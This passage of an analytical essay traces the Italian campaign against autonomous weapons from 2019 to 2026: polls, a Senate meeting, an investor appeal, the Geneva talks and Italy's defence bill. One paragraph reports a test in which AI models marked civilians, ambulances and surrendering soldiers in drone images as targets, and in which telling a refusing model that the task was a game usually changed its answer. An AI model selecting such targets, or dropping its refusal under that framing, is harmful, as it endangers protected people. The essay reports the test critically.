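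He may also have overestimated how ready the majority was to leave. The Geneva conference of November 2026 ended with two more years of work on rules and no ban (Haski, 2026, *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l’umanità*), although Italy and 94 other countries had asked for a treaty (Cavalli, 2026, *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*). Before that conference, in December 2024, the General Assembly had passed another resolution, which opened informal consultations that included civil society.

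With Italy about to host the G7 summit, Vignarca also suggested adding autonomous weapons to the demands that civil society groups would present there. Pope Francis told the summit in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. But the Vatican had worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence since at least 2020, so the speech is not evidence that Vignarca's suggestion had any effect.

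### What Italians told the pollsters

The campaigners could say that most Italians agreed with them. From 8 to 12 February 2019, the polling company Demetra surveyed 1,000 adults for Archivio Disarmo, half by telephone and half online. Demetra told respondents that some countries were developing "autonomous weapons" able to operate by themselves on the battlefield, and asked whether they were for or against. Among those who gave an opinion, 69% were against. Archivio Disarmo's *L’opinione pubblica italiana e le armi autonome* (2019) describes the survey as part of the network's and the coalition's activities, and the institute presented it eleven days before a round of talks in Geneva.

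Many Italians in the same survey also disliked weapons with a human pilot. Farruggia reports in IRIAD Review that 54% accepted the government's use of military drones only for reconnaissance and surveillance, 18% also accepted armed attacks, and 19% opposed any use. Some of the opposition to autonomous weapons may therefore be opposition to armed attacks in general.

Ipsos, which polled for the international coalition, found somewhat less opposition. In Italy, opposition rose from 54% in January 2017 to 59% in January 2021, according to Farruggia, while Battistelli and colleagues give the later figure as 58%. The 2021 survey covered 28 countries, and 61% of respondents overall were opposed, including more than half even in Russia, the United States, China and Israel.

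Archivio Disarmo's latest survey, which Demetra ran entirely online in early 2025, found 74% of respondents against autonomous weapons and 15% in favour. Battistelli and colleagues describe a sample of 800 adults in January and February, whereas Battistelli and Farruggia give 802 and the date 3 February. The results match, so this is presumably the same survey.

Battistelli and Farruggia report that opposition rose five points, from 69% in 2019 to 74% in 2025. But the 2019 figure leaves out people without an opinion, and the 2025 figure seems to include them. Without them, the 2025 figure would be about 83%, a rise of fourteen points. Part of that rise could come from dropping the telephone interviews. Opposition probably grew, but it is hard to say by how much.

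The 2025 answers also fit the campaign's shift to demanding human control. When Demetra asked whether people should keep control over these weapons' decisions to attack, 65% said always, 21% said the weapons should not exist, and 8% would let them act completely independently. But 60% had also said that using them was never justified, so many of those who chose human control may still oppose their use.

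There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. About 85% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about the subject. Asked about civilian deaths, 61% agreed that autonomous weapons would increase them, 32% that they would reduce them and 36% that they would make no difference. These add up to 129%, so a fair number of respondents agreed with contradictory statements. Battistelli and colleagues found that the public shared many of the experts' concerns, but they acknowledge that experts had helped design the questionnaire.

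Survey respondents also answered Vignarca's question about blame. If an autonomous weapon killed someone without justification, 61% would hold the government responsible, 12% the supervising officers and 4% the soldier who activated it. Opposition to these weapons was lower among young people, the group Vignarca's student audience came from. It was 67% among people aged 18 to 24 and 65% among those aged 25 to 34, compared with 84% among the over-65s.

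### From the theatre to parliament

Few people outside the theatre would have heard Vignarca's full argument. Archivio Disarmo's press release about the event, *Le guerre in mano alle macchine, il Premio Nobel Parisi* (2023), reduces his speech to four sentences on politics, dehumanisation, responsibility and human control, and omits his remarks on Gaza and the UN vote. Battistelli and colleagues list several programmes on military artificial intelligence shown on Rai 3, Rainews 24 and TV2000 between 2020 and 2023, but do not mention Vignarca as a guest on any of them.

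On 12 October 2024, at a ceremony on Rome's Capitoline Hill, Archivio Disarmo gave the Stop Killer Robots coalition its Golden Dove for Peace. Peter Asaro, vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepted the prize and warned that armies could use algorithms to conceal responsibility for war crimes. This went further than Vignarca's point about Gaza, because Asaro described deliberate concealment as well as confusion about whom to blame.

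Archivio Disarmo belongs to the coalition, so the prize was not independent recognition. But Asaro's visit helped the campaigners reach politicians. Four days before the ceremony, he joined an Archivio Disarmo delegation for a meeting with President Sergio Mattarella, arranged with the network. On 29 October, Archivio Disarmo, the network and Amnesty International Italia presented the campaign at an informal hearing of the Chamber of Deputies' foreign affairs committee.

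The Italian campaign had access to parliament, but few members signed the coalition's pledge. By 2025, 132 members of parliament worldwide had signed it, including 47 from Austria and three from Italy.

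## 2025 and 2026: the Senate, investors and the Geneva conference

On 15 January 2026 the network and Archivio Disarmo held a public meeting at the Italian Senate. Tino Magni, a senator from Alleanza Verdi e Sinistra, an opposition alliance of greens and the left, hosted it. The organisers wanted to restart the political debate, involve members of parliament from every party and get Italy to take an active part in future negotiations. But Archivio Disarmo's press release quotes eight speakers, none of them a politician, so it is hard to tell whether the other parties took any interest.

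### Eight speakers at the Senate

Vignarca told the meeting that people who work for peace should push for rules that guarantee meaningful human control. He said the newest weapons based on artificial intelligence were bringing the world ever closer to total autonomy and to a "completa disumanizzazione della guerra" (a complete dehumanisation of war). In 2023 he had described software that turns people into numbers as dehumanising. This time he seems to have also meant that people would no longer take part in the decisions.

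He was right about the direction, though "complete" dehumanisation was still a forecast. By August, Stop Killer Robots reported in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. However, activists quoted by the Associated Press in November said that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in some instances and had not been widely deployed.

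The physicist Giorgio Parisi called it ethically unacceptable for a weapon to decide who is an enemy and which civilian to spare. He admitted that states at war might see such weapons as an advantage, and pointed to the semi-autonomous drones that Russia and Ukraine use every day.

Tommaso Natoli of the Italian Red Cross argued that nobody can guarantee that autonomous systems will distinguish civilians from combatants when they choose targets. A test published in November gives his argument some support. According to Cavalli, the San Francisco company Vals showed drone images to 14 artificial intelligence models, which repeatedly picked out civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. When a model refused, telling it that this was a game usually changed its answer. Vals used no real weapons and flew no drones. The results are a reason for caution about adapting such models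 for targeting, but they are weak evidence about a system that an arms company has designed and tested for the purpose.

Riccardo Noury of Amnesty International Italia worried that victims would find it harder to get justice if no human was directly responsible. Vincenzo Paglia, an archbishop and former head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, warned of a "poisoned" alliance between nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. That danger is serious, but a protocol to a convention on conventional weapons would be an odd place to address it. The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, asked for clear commitments, a fixed timetable and formal negotiations.

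### Is existing law enough?

In his speech, Battistelli responded to the United States and Russia, which argue that a new treaty is unnecessary because the principles of existing humanitarian law already apply to every weapon. Italy held much the same view in 2018.

Battistelli replied that these principles are necessary for a lawful attack but too general to be sufficient. He wanted a treaty that would regulate research and development now, and later ban the use of systems without meaningful human control. He explained the point better in July, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intervista Il Sole24Ore a Fabrizio Battistelli* (2026). Humanitarian law, he said, is like a constitution, which needs ordinary laws before anyone can apply it. An officer on a battlefield has to know when and how he may fire.

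He also objected that the military powers want to judge their own compliance. His example was Lavender, Israeli software that indicates whether a person is a suspected terrorist. Battistelli described the army as willing to accept up to twenty civilian deaths in a strike on such a suspect. A government can call that proportionate, since the general rule sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths.

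It is a strong example of vague law, but the treaty the coalition wants might not help. The limits in the Red Cross proposal concern targets, places and times, and do not define how many civilian deaths are too many. The treaty also might not cover Lavender, which only recommends targets.

Defenders of existing law could also answer that armies can fill in the details themselves. Armies already issue rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. In *Applicazione di Artificial Intelligence per fini militari*, Cecchini, Comparato and colleagues (2023) examined how to adapt these orders to autonomous weapons. Most of the authors were officers on a course at Italy's defence college, and they wrote in their own name, not for the ministry. They valued the weapons for reacting faster and keeping operators out of danger, and noted that meaningful human control was neither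 codified nor universally accepted. Yet their criteria for reducing the risks included predictable behaviour, adequate information for the operator, a way to intervene, and limits on time, area and type of task.

This is close to what the Red Cross wants in a treaty, so the officers and the campaigners partly agree on what needs limiting. They may still disagree about who should set the limits. A government can change its rules of engagement from one operation to the next and may keep them secret. A treaty would give other states a fixed text for judging that government's conduct. That seems a better reason for a treaty than the vagueness of humanitarian law, which careful national orders could reduce.

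### The appeal to investors

Marco Carlizzi, president of the asset manager Etica, said at the Senate that directing investment towards peace was part of a responsible approach to development. Etica and the coalition were asking institutional investors to sign a joint statement. It urges governments to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control and ban systems that endanger people and reduce them to "objects and data points".

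The promoters added a financial argument to the moral one. According to Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds' *Sign the Investor Statement to regulate autonomous weapon systems*, markets need a treaty to know what is legally acceptable. A treaty would also give ethical funds a firm basis for dealing with the companies they invest in. A fund has a stronger case for asking an arms manufacturer to drop a product if the product is illegal than if the fund merely disapproves of it.

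A two-tier treaty would give investors much more certainty about the weapons it banned than about those it regulated. A fund could check fairly easily whether a company makes weapons designed to attack people. But the legality of the regulated weapons would depend on where and for how long an army used them, which the manufacturer may not know, let alone its shareholders. Legal certainty could also attract investment in the permitted weapons, which some of the statement's signatories might not welcome.

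The promoters cite the UN General Assembly vote of December 2024, when 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons. They describe it as confirming the need to start treaty negotiations, but the resolution set up a round of informal consultations. Their page on a platform for responsible investors shows two members, who may be the two promoters, so it doesn't show how many funds have signed.

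### Who spoke for the campaign

The campaign reached a wider audience through the radio interview in July 2026, which was with Battistelli rather than Vignarca. Battistelli directed listeners to the network's activities and said they could help by demonstrating non-violently outside parliament or lobbying politicians. He also mentioned the January meeting and the earlier visit to President Mattarella.

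Some of his details were unreliable. He said that a group of scientists had started the coalition in the United States, but non-governmental organisations launched it in London. He also said that Israeli operators in Gaza had ten seconds to approve a target, but the figure in his 2025 work with Farruggia was thirty.

The interviewer suspected that a programming fault was behind the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war there. Battistelli answered that the mistake was human, because American intelligence had failed to update its maps, and that people can err as badly as machines or worse. If the data listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard barracks, he said, the machine would recommend a strike, which would be the "right" answer for that data.

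He took this as proof that meaningful human control is necessary. But an officer with the same old map would probably have approved the strike too. Human control would have saved the school only if somebody had newer information or time to look for it. The case therefore supports the coalition's demand that users understand the place where a weapon will act, but gives much less support to merely requiring a person to approve each attack.

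Vignarca also gave a radio interview on 11 September that year, six days after government experts in Geneva had finished their text on autonomous weapons. *Un'altra difesa è possibile* (Pizzul, 2026) describes the interview as being about a collection of signatures for a law on non-violent civil defence. Five days after the interview, an Italian news site covered the Geneva text, but it interviewed van Rooijen rather than Vignarca. In January 2023 Vignarca had said that the scholars supplied information and the network took it to the public, but in the summer of 2026 a scholar and the coalition's director were themselves speaking to the public about autonomous weapons.

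### The September text

The expert group had been working since 2023 under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. During the night of 4 September 2026, it reached consensus on the basic elements of a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch, the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

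Russia, the United States and others obtained several cuts to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or ethical considerations. It covers only humanitarian law, whereas an earlier draft covered all international law. It also no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

These cuts weaken some of the campaign's main arguments more than others. The text keeps the connection between human control and the laws of war, which was always the easiest part for governments to accept. Removing traceability weakens the argument about the responsibility gap, because investigators need a record of what the machine did and why. Removing ethics leaves little of the objection to digital dehumanisation, because that objection doesn't depend on the weapon breaking any existing law. Even before the cuts,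 the coalition complained that the experts had not dealt with weapons that target people, which it considers a critical issue. Battistelli had asked in January for rules on research and development, but the text no longer covers design and development.

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement "a positive signal" in a polarised world. In Tgcom24's *Armi letali autonome, parla van Rooijen (Stop Killer Robots)* (2026), van Rooijen called it a step in the right direction but said it was not binding and did not fully address the legal, ethical and humanitarian problems.

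### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico and NPR, writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States, whose defence department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, suggested five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

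The chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, announced a compromise at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November. States will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, and a group of experts will report in 2028. Thöni told AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

According to Cavalli, the network called this mandate "annacquato", or watered down. The coalition also called it watered down, in English, and complained that there was no clear path to a binding treaty. Thöni considered the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

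Since 2023 the experts' mandate had been to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Under the new mandate, states are to elaborate the instrument itself, but the phrase about its nature remains, so the result in 2028 could still be a set of voluntary guidelines. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. That follows the structure of the two-tier approach, but without the ethical grounds on which the coalition would ban weapons that target people.

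In its August briefing, the coalition pointed out that supporters of a treaty had another option, since any party may propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By September, 70 parties favoured moving to negotiations, so in theory the majority existed.

The 70 governments might not all have signed a request to go around Russia and the United States. In the last hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The coalition's briefing also leaves open whether an Article 8 conference would decide by vote or by consensus. If it needed consensus, any state attending could block the result again. So far the majority has not made the move to another forum that Vignarca forecast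 in 2023.

### Counting the two sides

Reports of the conference give different numbers of states in favour, largely because they count different things.

| States | When | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | December 2024 | A General Assembly resolution that set up informal consultations | Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds |
| 130 | August 2026 | A binding instrument, in principle | Stop Killer Robots |
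| 76, including 70 parties to the convention | September 2026 | Moving to negotiations on binding rules | Human Rights Watch |
| More than 95 | November 2026 | A treaty, by the campaign's provisional count | Cavalli |
| Around 100 | November 2026 | Binding rules within a short time | Farge |

Voting for a resolution is easy for a government, and more governments like the idea of a treaty than are prepared to start writing one, which explains most of the drop from 166 to 76. The rise to more than 95 in two months is harder to explain. Some states may have declared themselves only when there was a decision to take. The campaigners may also have counted more generously, since the November count was provisional and included Italy even though Italy was open to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Haski writes that more than a hundred countries wanted to ban the weapons, but many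 of them were asking for binding rules rather than a total ban.

Sources also differ on how many countries opposed binding rules. Cavalli names the United States and Russia, while Farge and Haski add Israel. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted, bringing the total to seven. The shorter lists probably name the most prominent opponents. Haski thinks China was just as reluctant but could protect its image in the global south by letting Russia and the United States block the rules.

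France has at least partly changed sides. In 2018 the network listed France among five countries that refused to start negotiations, but in November 2026 France asked for a "hybrid" document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany wanted an "international instrument" and avoided the word "protocol".

### Italy in Geneva and in Rome

Italy went further than France or Germany. According to the coalition's provisional count, which Cavalli takes from the network, Italy was one of the countries asking for a binding negotiation to finish within a year, which was also the coalition's timetable. Italy remained open to a mixed instrument.

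Italy had moved gradually from its position of 2018. It co-sponsored the UN resolution of 2023, and in 2025 it presented a working paper on the human element with other states. According to its Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, Italy argued that year for "appropriate human control" over the whole life cycle of the weapons. "Appropriate" is a looser word than "meaningful", though control over the whole life cycle would include design and development, which the September text no longer covered. These steps do not explain why the government changed its mind. By November most of the convention's parties wanted negotiations, so Italy was not acting alone and took little risk.

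At home, the same government presented bill 2028, on national defence capability, to the Senate on 10 September, days after the experts had finished in Geneva. Article 5 covers military drones and uncrewed ships. The Senate's research service refers to aircraft under "remote or autonomous" control, and to uncrewed ships that are under a naval officer's authority even when they operate autonomously. On 2 December the bill was still at its first reading, before the foreign affairs and defence committee.

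Cavalli argues, with some justification, that this contradicts Italy's position in Geneva, but "autonomous" can describe navigation as well as shooting. A ship that steers itself is not an autonomous weapon if a sailor still has to choose the target and fire. As Cavalli describes it, article 5 neither authorises machines to choose whom to attack nor rules it out.

Amendments by three senators from Alleanza Verdi e Sinistra, De Cristofaro, Cucchi and Magni, would exclude weapons that can select and hit targets without meaningful human control. They would also make every new purchasing programme subject to a binding opinion that the parliamentary committees adopt by a two-thirds majority. Magni had hosted the campaigners in January, so he was already interested in the subject, but there is no evidence that the meeting led to the amendments.

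Cavalli thinks that a government in favour of a treaty need only accept the demands. The first is close to what Italy supports abroad, although a minister could answer that an Italian law, unlike a treaty, would bind only Italy. There might also be an argument about automatic ship defences such as the Dardo. The second demand is much harder for any government to accept, because a two-thirds rule would often let the opposition stop arms purchases that have nothing to do with autonomy.

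If the amendments fail, neither Italy's general law on artificial intelligence nor the European Union's AI Act would require a person to control an autonomous weapon. Article 6 of the Italian law, law 132 of 2025, exempts what the armed forces do for national defence, and the AI Act exempts systems for exclusively military use. Humanitarian law would still apply to any autonomous weapon that Italy bought.
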